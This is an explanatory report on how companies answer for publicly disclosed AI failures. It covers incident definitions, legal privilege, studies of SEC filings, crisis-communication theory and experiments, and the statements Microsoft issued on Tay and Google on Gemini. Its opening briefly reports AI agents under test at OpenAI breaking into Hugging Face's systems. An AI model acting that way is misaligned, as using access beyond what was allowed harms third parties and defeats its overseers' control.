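# How companies respond when failures of their AI systems become public

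## What is a disclosed AI safety failure, and in what ways can a company respond?

An AI safety failure is an event in which an artificial intelligence system harms someone or nearly does. It becomes a disclosed failure when people outside the company learn of it. The company then has to decide what to say, which outsiders to give access and what to change, usually while customers, investors, reporters and lawyers want different things from it. The question drew wide attention after July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI reported that August. But the question is older than that. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, drawn from three public databases.

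### Incidents, and who answers for them

Organisations that track AI incidents define the term differently. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the official definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of certain legal obligations, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm counts only as a "hazard", a distinction that the OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains as one between actual and potential harm.

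The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from press reports, uses a looser definition, which includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) quote this definition in *From Incidents to Insights*, which analysed 962 of the database's entries.

An AI incident here is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm, or nearly did. This looser sense works better for judging a company's conduct because a near miss can expose the same defect as an accident, and a company that learns of one faces the same choice about whether to investigate. Incidents in the database are alleged, so an entry means that somebody made a plausible claim. The company may dispute, sometimes correctly, that harm occurred or that its system had any part in it.

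The developer that built an AI system and the deployer that put it to use may both have to answer for the same incident. (The EU's AI Act, whose definitions are in the European Commission's *Article 3*, uses "provider" for roughly what this report calls a developer, and does not count a person using AI privately as a deployer.) In almost 45% of the entries that Richards and colleagues analysed, one organisation filled both roles. If two organisations split the roles, each can blame the other. When an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-generated articles under fake authors in the magazine, said it had licensed the articles from another firm, which had assured it that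 humans wrote them. Either reply could be true, but patients and readers could not learn from it who was going to fix the problem.

### How a failure becomes public

Some AI failures are public as soon as they happen. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, began posting racist and sexist messages on Twitter within a day of its launch. Other failures stay hidden until someone reveals them, whether the company itself, the person harmed, an outside researcher, a journalist, an employee, or a court that orders the company to hand over documents. NewsGuard, an outside organisation, found that TikTok's recommendation feed steered new users to false or misleading content about the war in Ukraine within an hour of their signing up. Reporting a failure to a regulator may not make it public. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but, as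 Allmendinger and colleagues point out, not to the public.

Listed companies can disclose AI incidents in the filings they must make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but they seldom do. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents against these filings and found that the companies themselves had reported 33 of the incidents. The filings exist for investors, so the figure is weak evidence that companies stay silent elsewhere. A company may well have written about the same incident on its blog.

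The route matters because it determines who gives the first account. A company that discloses first chooses the timing, facts and wording, and reporters start from its version. If somebody else exposes the failure, the company has to answer a version already in circulation, perhaps before its engineers know what happened. But a company that goes first may not have all the facts yet. Crisis communicators often hold back details early on because they may have to correct them later, according to interviews cited in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024). *How to tell the crisis*, a study of companies that disclose their own violations, describes a well-established tension between legal counsel and crisis teams, since best practice in crisis management favours quick and full disclosure, but companies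 fear the legal consequences of what a spokesperson says.

Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when a wrongdoer confesses before someone else reveals the wrongdoing. In the main experiment by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, 201 Canadian students read about a politician whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some learnt this from an oversight committee and others from the politician, who in some versions also explained why he was coming forward or how his team had found the donation. When the researchers pooled this experiment with five others, they found that such explanations made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy and credible, but no more expert, even when he had done nothing to repair the harm.

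The added sentences described the confession and contained no substantial new facts about the offence, yet people responded more favourably when they were included. This is a reason to doubt that a prompt, open-sounding announcement means the company has found out what went wrong.

These were judgements of individuals, such as doctors and politicians, and the evidence on companies is patchier. In *Softening the blow* (2013), consumers reacted less badly to negative news when the company broke it than when a third party did, but the source made no difference for companies that already had a good reputation. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that breaking the news first worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. Going first therefore gives a company control over the story and often some goodwill, but it does not show whether the company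 has repaired anything.

### Three kinds of response, and a test

Legal containment means limiting a company's liability or controlling what others can learn and prove, for example by contesting a claim in court or settling on condition of silence. A public relations response is a statement that serves to protect the company's reputation, whether or not the system changes. A substantive response means finding out why the system failed, changing what caused the failure, and giving outsiders the means to check both.

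Most responses mix substantive action, containment and public relations, so it helps to judge each act separately by whether it changes the system or what outsiders can know and check. An act that repairs the system or opens it to inspection is at least part of a substantive response. An act that keeps information from outsiders or shifts the burden of the harm onto somebody else is containment. If the system runs as before and outsiders have learnt only that the company regrets what happened, the act is public relations, even if the regret is sincere.

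After its Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, Google acknowledged "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions", said that it was working on a fix, and conceded that the results were "missing the mark". The statement was a fairly plain admission, but it did not explain what had gone wrong inside the system or what Google would do differently. The promised fix would count as a separate response once Google made it. Richards and colleagues found the same gap in each of the handful of official replies they identified, including Microsoft's blog post on Tay, *Learning from Tay's introduction*. The companies said they intended to learn but did not say what they were learning.

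Switching off a faulty feature passes half the test because it changes the system. That may be the right thing to do on the first day, but it doesn't explain why the feature failed, and the fault can come back with the next release. Richards and colleagues put temporarily disabled features among the mostly insubstantial responses in their sample. This seems a little harsh on the act itself, but fair if the company does nothing more.

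### An invented example: dangerous medical advice

Suppose that a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website, using a model that it licenses from an AI developer. A customer with a fever asks whether she can take another full dose of paracetamol two hours after the last one. The chatbot answers that she can. She keeps to that schedule for a day and ends up in hospital with liver damage, and her brother sends the transcript to a newspaper. The chain now has to say something, and its lawyer drafts this:

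> "Our terms of use state that the assistant does not provide medical advice, and we cannot comment further on a matter that may lead to litigation."

A reader of this legal containment learns what the chain will argue if the customer sues, and that the chain expects her to. The reader learns nothing about the chatbot, and the next customer who asks it about a fever is no safer. The argument may also be weak. EU law uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use outside a system's intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour, and asking a pharmacy's chatbot about pills is highly predictable.

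The press office has a warmer draft, which is a public relations response:

> "We are deeply sorry for what this customer has been through, and we are working hard to make our assistant even safer."

The reader learns from this that the chain accepts that something bad happened, which is useful. The rest is uninformative because the chain doesn't say what it is "working hard" on or give a date, so no later discovery could show the claim to be false.

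A substantive reply might run as follows:

> "An update on 3 March cut the assistant off from our dosage table. We restored the link on 9 March, warned the 212 other customers who received wrong doses, and published our test questions so that anyone can repeat the test."

The sentence now gives the reader a cause, a repair and a sense of scale, and the reader can immediately try the published questions on the chatbot. It could still be false or leave out something worse. But publishing a false version would be risky, because customers, the developer and anyone with a browser could expose parts of it. The sentence also tells the injured woman's lawyer about 212 more errors, so the chain's own lawyer has probably asked to remove that part.

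The developer would have a duty to reply separately, because only it is well placed to find out whether its model gives the same advice in other companies' products.

### Root causes and legal privilege

Even the good reply identifies only the immediate trigger. A root-cause investigation also examines the design, training and management decisions behind a failure. Here, it would examine why the chain's staff could release that update without a test catching the fault, and why the model gave a confident answer with no dosage table to draw on. Richards and colleagues cite a rare public example, Macrae's 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. The study identified 24 sources of risk, some technological and others organisational or cultural. Macrae could do this because official investigators had published detailed reports on the crash, and no such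 reports exist for most AI incidents.

An internal inquiry of that depth produces a document that an opponent in court would want to read. Legal privilege lets a company withhold certain communications with lawyers, and work prepared for litigation, from that opponent. It does not cover the underlying events. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), which arose from a drug company's internal inquiry into payments to foreign officials. The Court wrote that the privilege extends "only to communications and not to facts". The pharmacy chain could therefore withhold its lawyer's memo about the update, but telling a lawyer about the chatbot's answer would not make that answer secret.

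Litigants sometimes wrongly take that line to mean that a right to the facts includes a right to a lawyer's record of them. *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025), a note by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes a former deputy sheriff who relied on the line to demand the notes of the lawyer who had investigated her complaint.

### Why the test looks at acts and leaves motives aside

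One document can serve several purposes at once, as in the best-known example, from computer security. In 2019 the bank Capital One discovered a breach that had exposed the data of 100 million customers. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day, and together they engaged the security firm Mandiant to investigate at the lawyers' direction (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*). Mandiant's report set out a timeline, the controls that had failed and the repairs the bank should make. It went first to the lawyers, who passed it to the bank's legal department, its board and certain technical staff.

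When customers sued, Capital One claimed that the report was protected from disclosure. The court ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank had not shown that the report would have been different if no lawsuit had been expected. The report plainly had both a legal and a practical use. To decide which purpose drove such a report, American judges weigh factors including who hired the investigators, who supervised them, who paid and who read the result. Schwarcz and colleagues find that judges reach seemingly inconsistent answers in similar cases. The law firm's later guidance, Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), concedes that courts have "increasingly chipped away" at the protection, but it still begins with who hired the investigator and for what purpose.

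Even judges who can order a company to produce its contracts and emails struggle to determine why a report was written, so a newspaper reader has little hope of doing so. The same paragraphs of a published incident report may inform the public, calm investors and prepare a defence. But readers can see whether the report gives a cause, a change and a way to check them, and they can look for the same things in a securities filing. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta added AI agents to the risks it lists for investors without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. This gave investors a limited warning but told outsiders almost nothing about the event.

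Leaving motives aside also means crediting companies for changes they made to their systems under pressure. Cruise, a self-driving car company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute all three changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

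Respectable motives do not excuse an act that leaves everyone knowing less. From more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that law firms overseeing breach inquiries increasingly tell the technical investigators not to write a final report. The lawyers may want only to protect their client, but the client's engineers then have to repair the system without a written account of how it failed.

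## How often do companies answer for AI failures at all?

No authority keeps a register of what companies say after an AI failure, so researchers have searched a database of press reports and listed companies' investor filings. They found very few company responses in either source. Neither was designed to collect such responses, though, so some are missing from the data.

### Replies in the AI Incident Database

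The founders of the AI Incident Database modeled it on aviation, where investigators publish detailed accident reports that the whole industry can learn from. Press articles about AI failures rarely contain that sort of detail, so the database's team decided to collect responses from the companies involved, a practice already well known in the security industry (Schwartz, 2022, *Introducing AI Incident Responses*).

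The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* sets a low bar for what counts as a response. The reply must be public and official, come from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system, and acknowledge the incident directly and without prompting. It need not give a cause or promise a change, so a one-line admission on a company blog would qualify.

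When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, its 962 incidents came with 4,743 press reports. Editors had tagged 163 of those reports as responses, and the 163 belonged to just 48 incidents, or 5% of the total. After reading them, the researchers concluded that only five met the database's own definition. (Their paper puts this once as five out of 64 and once as five out of 163. The larger number must be right, because they also write that 97% of the tagged responses failed the definition, and five out of 64 would make that 92%.)

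Many of the other 158 came from people who had neither built nor run the system. After AI-generated nude images of students circulated at a high school in New Jersey, editors tagged 21 responses, which covered the reactions of parents, the school, the police and politicians. Others were a spokesperson's replies to a journalist or regulator, as with the sepsis algorithm and the *Sports Illustrated* articles. Richards and colleagues class these replies as indirect. The rule is strict enough to exclude a full account of the cause if the company emailed it to a newspaper, while counting an empty apology that the company posted itself. The five are therefore only the unprompted official statements, and more companies than that said something.

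Even the official statements contained little. A security-robot company issued a "Field Incident Report" after one of its machines collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre, but like Google and Microsoft, it did not say what it was learning. Microsoft did describe how it had tested its chatbot Tay, and then called Twitter "the logical place" to meet a massive group of users. Richards and colleagues object that this presented a contentious decision, to release the chatbot to so many people at once, as an ordinary next step.

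The editors probably missed quite a few replies, so the figure of five is best read as a minimum. Somebody has to find a reply, submit it and tag it, and a few prolific submitters supply much of the material. One of them told the researchers that they stopped searching for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when time ran out. A reply that a company posts in its own newsroom a month later could easily be missed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that the editors have spent years developing guidelines, but they still drifted from their own definition of a response. They also began tagging responses only in 2023, though even since then just 5.8% of new incidents have had one tagged.

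### Who gets an answer

Richards and colleagues found that responses were no more common when it was clear which company to ask. A single organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a tagged response. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demand more from society at large when they have nobody to hold responsible.

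That may well be true of the public, but it is poor evidence about companies. An unknown developer can't issue a statement, so the responses to these incidents came from other people, and their large share lowers every other group's share. Without these incidents, the 45% and 33% become roughly 50% and 46%, a difference of about one incident in a sample this small. So a known name doesn't seem to make an answer more likely, but these figures give almost no reason to think it makes an answer less likely.

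The finding that organisations harmed by AI get better answers than individual users is based on even fewer cases. Microsoft responded to Tay's abuse of users with a blog post, but when one of its systems harmed an organisation, it launched an official probe within a month. Richards and colleagues call this evidence "tentative", and one company's conduct in two incidents can't support a much stronger claim. The idea is plausible because an organisation can afford lawyers and may be able to take its business elsewhere. However, a company can open a probe without publishing what it finds.

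Companies mostly did not respond when their AI systems harmed individual users. Large technology companies had both built and deployed the system in 174 such incidents, but only seven had a tagged response, even when companies of every size that had done both were counted. In three of the seven, authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data law. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial. The researchers also found no response from a large developer in the typical case where another business had deployed its language model. In the pharmacy example, that would leave the chain to answer alone for a fault that might lie in the developer's model.

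### What listed companies must tell investors

Companies listed in the United States have, in principle, less freedom to stay silent. They must disclose material risks in their filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they can face legal liability for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares.

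Under this test, which accountants call financial materiality, an injury to a stranger matters only if it may lead to a fine, a lawsuit or lost sales for the company. Under the broader standard of impact materiality, a company would also have to disclose risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost it anything. Some European rules apply both standards, but the SEC's do not.

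Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies disclose AI incidents and the related risks under the American standard. They gathered 18,229 filings from 328 companies and compared them with their 9,001 incidents. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted each incident and each passage on AI in the filings into one of 24 risk types, such as privacy breaches or false information. The researchers then checked whether a company had disclosed the relevant risk type before the incident, and whether it disclosed that risk type in its next regular filing or reported the incident in a separate one.

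Most incidents dropped out at the start, because 6,771 of them involved no company registered with the SEC. Another 329 lacked a suitable filing before or after the event. That left 1,901:

| When the company disclosed the risk type | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

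Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which a system malfunctions, gives false information or comes under attack, but for only 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news environment or concentration of power. To test whether this gap could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. For risks disclosed in advance, the rates expected by chance were 54% for system failures and 29% for social system harms, while the actual rates were 62% and 1%. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that harms to society at large stay out of the filings because no particular person can make the company pay for them. This is a reasonable inference, but they observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost.

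The share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The timing suggests that companies started warning about AI when everyone else was talking about it, rather than in response to their own failures. The researchers found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk. Of these, 94% fell in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year.

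### One covered and one missed incident at Alphabet

Two incidents from November 2024 at Alphabet, Google's parent company, show how little the labels "covered" and "missed" reveal about whether a company answered.

In the covered incident, a 29-year-old graduate student asked the Gemini chatbot for help with a question about challenges facing ageing adults. Gemini called him "a burden on society" and asked him to die. The coding model classified this as toxic content. Alphabet had already warned in its January 2024 annual filing that its AI efforts "may give rise to risks related to harmful content", among other problems. In its next annual filing, in February 2025, Alphabet added "violation of rights of publicity" to the list but did not change the words about harmful content, so an investor comparing the two filings would not have learnt of the incident.

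The missed incident concerned changes to Google's search algorithms. Duvar English's *Google restrictions threaten independent media in Turkey, spark backlash* reported a claim by Turkish journalist Bahadır Özgür that the changes had cut news sites' readership by 60–80% and their revenue by about as much. Google Turkey had issued no statement at that point, and Alphabet disclosed no risk of this type in the filings before or after. But by March 2025 a Google spokesperson was arguing that the changes did not target individual websites and were meant to improve search overall, according to Arab News' *Turkiye’s independent news websites face closure risk after Google changes* (2025). Alphabet had thus responded publicly to an incident missing from its filings, though only with a denial.

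Matching incidents to warnings by risk type is a generous test. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 94 covered incidents and found that in 89 of them the company had at least described the kind of harm that occurred. But nearly half of those matches rested on a general sentence like Alphabet's. A stricter test would have counted more incidents as missed. Even if a warning about any AI harm had been enough, 26% of incidents would still have had no match.

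The coding seems less of a worry, because on a sample of 100 incidents the model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The model may have mislabeled some of the other incidents, but errors at a similar rate would hardly account for the gap between 67% and 2%.

### How often companies name the incident itself

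Figures about the specific event are a better guide to whether companies answer for their failures than figures about the type of risk. Of the 845 covered incidents, 378 led to no change in the relevant passage, and 368 led only to rewording that added nothing about the risk. In 23 cases, about 1% of all 1,901 incidents, the company revised the passage to refer to the technology, product or harm involved, as Tesla did when it mentioned its Full Self-Driving feature by name after a fatal crash. Companies reported 33 incidents themselves, or 1.7% of the total.

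In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) linked 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies and searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident for disclosure of it. In four cases (1.3%), the company identified the incident. In three more, it reported a lawsuit or other legal consequence without properly describing what had happened, although a second coder disagreed about all three. For 278 incidents, they found only general language about a similar technology or harm, and the language matched both in only 84 of these. They found nothing relevant for the remaining 22. To check their search terms, they read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosures.

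Two teams using different methods both arrived at between 1% and 2%. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both drew on the AI Incident Database, and in both samples a few large companies, chiefly Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft, account for most of the incidents. When Chincholikar and Chawla excluded the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5% of the remaining cases still had neither kind of disclosure.

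The exceptions mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for winding down a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment for Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors could be identified in the filings. Seven disclosures are too few to show whether worse harm makes disclosure more likely. Even if companies had disclosed severe incidents five times as often as minor ones, the study would have had only a 56% chance of detecting the difference.

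The companies did not necessarily break the law. A single incident may be immaterial to a company of Alphabet's size, and no general American rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period that Chincholikar and Chawla studied. A company takes a greater legal risk if it describes a harm as hypothetical after the harm has happened. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the SEC has settled such charges with Facebook, Yahoo's successor Altaba and the publisher Pearson.

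Both teams also left out what companies published elsewhere, such as on their websites or in earnings calls. All of these counts start from incidents that reached the news, mostly in English, so they exclude failures that companies kept quiet.

Neither study of the filings covers OpenAI or Anthropic, because they are not registered with the SEC. Yet OpenAI is linked to more incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' collection than any registered company except Alphabet.

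## What do apologies, denials and explanations achieve?

Companies that respond can draw on decades of research into which replies protect a reputation. Public relations scholars developed the dominant theories in this field, according to Elgueta-Ruiz, Sadi and colleagues (2026), who cite William Benoit and Timothy Coombs.

### Two theories of what to say

Benoit's image repair theory sorts replies to an accusation into five types. The pharmacy chain whose chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of paracetamol could use any of them:

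- Denial: the chatbot never gave that advice, or the developer's model is to blame.
- Evading responsibility: nobody could have foreseen what the update would do.
- Reducing offensiveness: the chatbot answers thousands of other questions correctly.
- Corrective action: the chain has restored the link to its dosage table, or promises to.
- Apology, which Benoit calls "mortification": the chain admits fault and asks for forgiveness.

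One statement can combine several types of response. A promise to fix a problem and a finished repair both count as corrective action, although only the repair protects the next customer. That difference matters less if crisis management is more about perception than reality, as Benoit argues according to Wikipedia's *Crisis communication*.

Coombs's situational crisis communication theory adds advice on which reply to choose. It assumes that people look for someone to hold responsible when something goes wrong, and judge a company by whether the cause lay inside it and whether it could have prevented the harm. *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication* (Choi, 2024) describes the theory's three kinds of crisis. People see the company as a victim itself in a victim crisis, believe it meant no harm in an accidental one, and blame its negligence or mismanagement in a preventable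 one. Under the theory, the more people blame the company, the more it should concede, moving from denial through excuses to apology and compensation.

The advice therefore depends on what the public believes caused the failure. If customers blame hackers, a company can follow the theory and concede little, even if its engineers know that a careless release was to blame. Coombs also classes technical errors as accidents, for which a company need concede less. Choi objects that harmful AI behaviour often comes from causes such as biased training data rather than from a simple defect. A company that treats a discriminatory hiring tool as a technical error may accept too little blame.

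### Whom or what to blame

AI gives a company more things to blame. It can say that the algorithm made the decision, that users abused the system, that a supplier was responsible (as the publisher of *Sports Illustrated* said of its articles), or that the technology is new and bound to make mistakes. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, showed 58 American consumers a news report about a company's faulty chatbot. The report suggested that the company, its customers, the chatbot or the developer might be responsible, and the participants did not agree on which one was.

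Prahl and Goh (2021), in *“Rogue machines” and crisis communication*, reviewed 23 AI failures, including the companies' statements and the media coverage. They found that several responses from existing theories could work and that others tended to fail. They also identified an emerging strategy in which companies take advantage of the uncertainty about who is accountable for AI. Jimenez Barreto and colleagues use Prahl and Goh's term "mirroring" for a company's attempt to blame the public for misusing the technology.

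A review of 23 cases can't show that a reply caused the coverage that followed. Companies with minor failures may favour certain replies, and would probably have received milder coverage whatever they said. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who reads which reply.

In their main experiment, Jimenez Barreto and colleagues gave 586 Americans a news story about an invented airline's chatbot failure, followed by a reply in which the airline blamed its customers. When the reply expressed no empathy, the airline's reputation averaged 3.96 on a seven-point scale if the news story had also blamed customers, but 3.46 if it had blamed the airline, the chatbot or the developer. When the reply expressed empathy while still blaming customers, the averages were 4.28 and 4.29 respectively, so empathy made up for contradicting the news story. The researchers conclude that this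 strategy can significantly reduce damage to a company's reputation. However, every version of the reply blamed the customers, so the experiment did not test whether an apology would have done better.

Blaming the algorithm may help too. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) found in eight experiments that consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had made a harmful error than when a person had. People see an algorithm as less able to intend and act, so they hold it less responsible. The paper also found that people hold an algorithm more responsible when it has human features, such as a name, so a company that has given its chatbot a name and a personality can expect less forgiveness.

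Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that a company which says "the algorithm made the decision" hides the human judgements behind the data, design and deployment. A company can also blur responsibility by saying that humans made the decision. When a lawsuit accused the insurer UnitedHealth of using a faulty algorithm to deny care, the company replied that human reviewers made every coverage decision and that the algorithm was only a guide.

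Killoran and Park want institutions to treat public blame as evidence about the failure. If people say they don't understand how a system reached its answer, the system may be too opaque. If they complain that it overruled them, it may have taken too much authority away from humans. Outright condemnation suggests that the system did something people consider unacceptable, which a technical fix alone may not address. Killoran and Park make this case in an opinion article, and they haven't tested whether sorting complaints this way helps to find the cause of a failure.

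### Choi's experiment on three replies

Choi recruited 656 American adults online and kept the 532 who passed her attention checks. They read a description of Hexxa, an invented company, and rated it. They then read a report that Hexxa's AI recruiting tool favoured men, together with one of three replies:

- In the denial, Hexxa said that it had built the tool for research and never used it on applicants. Amazon had said much the same about its own biased hiring tool.
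- In the excuse, Hexxa blamed outside data and called the bias unintended.
- In the apology, Hexxa said sorry, halted the tool and promised to bring in outside experts to correct it.

Choi showed some participants only the reply, and others the reply with a "low" or "high" message of care. The low message mentioned, in general terms, people's feelings and Hexxa's relationships with them. The high message also mentioned $2 million for diversity and ethical responsibilities, and a research partnership with a university.

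The apology did best. It raised the score for people's relationship with Hexxa, which combines trust, satisfaction and similar attitudes, from 3.90 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. The excuse raised it by 0.23, and the denial made no significant difference. Hexxa's reputation rose by about one point after the apology, barely moved after the excuse and fell by 0.34 after the denial. (Choi's text calls this fall non-significant, but her own test gives p < .001, so it is very unlikely to be chance.)

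Choi reports a Cohen's d of 1.12 for the apology's effect on the relationship score, but her table lists 1.12 as the standard deviation of the changes. Cohen's d is the average change divided by a standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. Dividing the average rise of 0.92 by 1.12 gives about 0.82, which is still large by the usual convention. The choice of reply accounted for about 13% of the variation in relationship scores and 10% in reputation, so most of the difference between participants had other causes.

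Hexxa's reputation was better after participants read about its biased hiring tool and its apology than before they knew of the bias. They had only just read about the company in a short description, so they may have learned more about it from a decent reply than from the failure. A company that people already know might gain less from apologizing.

The message of care changed the results a great deal. These are the average reputation scores after each combination:

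| Reply | No message of care | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Excuse | 3.66 | 4.36 | 4.44 |
| Apology | 4.28 | 4.82 | 5.93 |

The largest step in the table, from 4.82 to 5.93, came from a single added paragraph, the one with the $2 million and the research partnership. Neither would directly correct the tool. Yet the same paragraph barely improved the reputation of a company that had offered an excuse, which suggests that participants weren't simply impressed by money. They seem to have rewarded it mainly when Hexxa had also admitted the fault and stopped using the tool. (It did make people more willing to recommend Hexxa after an excuse, from 3.37 to 4.02.)

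Hexxa apologised and halted the tool in the same reply, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two, and the halt may account for much of the reply's effect. Participants also didn't learn whether the denial was true. If Hexxa had never used the tool on applicants, a denial would have been honest but would still have damaged the company's reputation somewhat.

Denial also did worst in an earlier paper by Choi that used a similar scenario, but apology and excuse did not differ significantly, according to PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis*. The safer conclusion is therefore that denial does badly, at least when people have reason to believe the accusation.

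### What Microsoft and Google said

Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) appeared two days after the company launched its chatbot. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, answered for Google, where he was a senior vice president. Google's first short statement on the images had given no cause, but his longer post did. The main points of the two posts sort as follows:

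| | Microsoft on Tay | Raghavan on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a cause | A "coordinated attack" by some users exploited a vulnerability, which Microsoft had failed to prepare for | Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, without allowing for prompts where a range was wrong; the model also became too cautious |
| Report or promise a change | Tay is offline until Microsoft can better anticipate malicious intent; work on the vulnerability is under way | Google has switched off images of people until it improves them, and will test the feature extensively |
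| Only reassure | The tweets do not represent Microsoft; some 40 million people use its chatbot XiaoIce in China; the company will "remain steadfast" in learning | Google wants the feature to work well for everyone; AI has "huge potential"; Google will keep acting on problems |

Only two of the roughly 26 sentences in Microsoft's post deal directly with the cause. Neither identifies the vulnerability, so another company building a chatbot could not have learnt from the post what to avoid. Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". This is a real but narrow admission, since Microsoft accepted responsibility for a lack of foresight and attributed the attack itself to users.

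A day earlier, a Microsoft spokesperson had blamed the tweets on "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft kept this explanation in its apology and added an admission. Some of the press accepted the explanation. The BBC's *Tay* attributed the chatbot's views to "nurture, not nature" and added that people on the internet can be cruel. Both points are fair, but they draw attention to the users and away from Microsoft's decision to let a chatbot learn from them in public.

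Microsoft's promise about Tay's return was specific enough for people to tell that the company had broken it. Five days after the post, Microsoft accidentally put the chatbot back on Twitter during testing, and it posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

Google's explanation was better. Raghavan published it the day after the company paused the feature, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* also reports. He traced the main fault to something Google itself had done, and gave examples of prompts that should produce exactly what the user asks for, such as "a Black teacher in a classroom". Anyone could try these once the feature returned, much like the pharmacy chain's published test questions.

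But his second cause, that the model became more cautious than Google intended, describes what happened without explaining why. He also left out how the tuning worked and why nobody caught the problem before launch, which a root-cause investigation would have to cover.

Further down, Raghavan wrote that hallucinations, or false outputs, are "a known challenge with all LLMs", the large language models behind such chatbots. This is true but has little to do with the incorrect images, which he had just attributed to how Google tuned the feature. A reader who remembered only the later passage might conclude that every AI company had the same problem and that Google had merely been unlucky.

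### A better reputation with the same fault

The experiments measured what people thought of a company and whether they would support it. They could not measure whether companies repaired their systems, because the companies were fictional. A response can therefore succeed by every measure in these studies even if the company never fixes the fault.

In Choi's results, for example, Hexxa's reputation averaged 4.44 after the excuse with the high message of care, which promised no change to the recruiting tool. It averaged 4.28 after the plain apology, in which Hexxa halted the tool and called in experts. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that participants preferred the reply with the repair, though a job applicant would have much more reason to prefer it.

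The conflict is even clearer in *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), in which Srinivasan and her co-author summarise their experiments for marketers. They advise companies not to publicise human supervision of an algorithm after an error, although they accept that such supervision may help to fix the error. They recommend publicising technological supervision instead, because consumers then react less negatively. A company could follow this advice and still have people supervise the algorithm, but it would be telling customers about the measure that reassured them, whether or not that measure fixed the error.

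Some researchers have criticised this focus on image. Chon and Kim write that theories of impression management have largely dominated research on crisis communication, and they propose an approach based on problem solving. They developed a scale with six principles and found that the public was more forgiving of companies that scored higher on it. However, forgiveness is again a measure of what the public feels.

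There is still a good case for public apologies, because a clear one can commit a company to repairs. If a company says it has switched a system off, customers and employees can catch it if the system is still running. Because Microsoft had set a condition for Tay's return, the chatbot's accidental return broke a promise as well as embarrassing the company. Google identified a feature the public could watch and prompts they could try. If people reward an apology most when it comes with a halt and a plan, as Choi's results suggest, even a company that cares only about its image has a reason to announce both.

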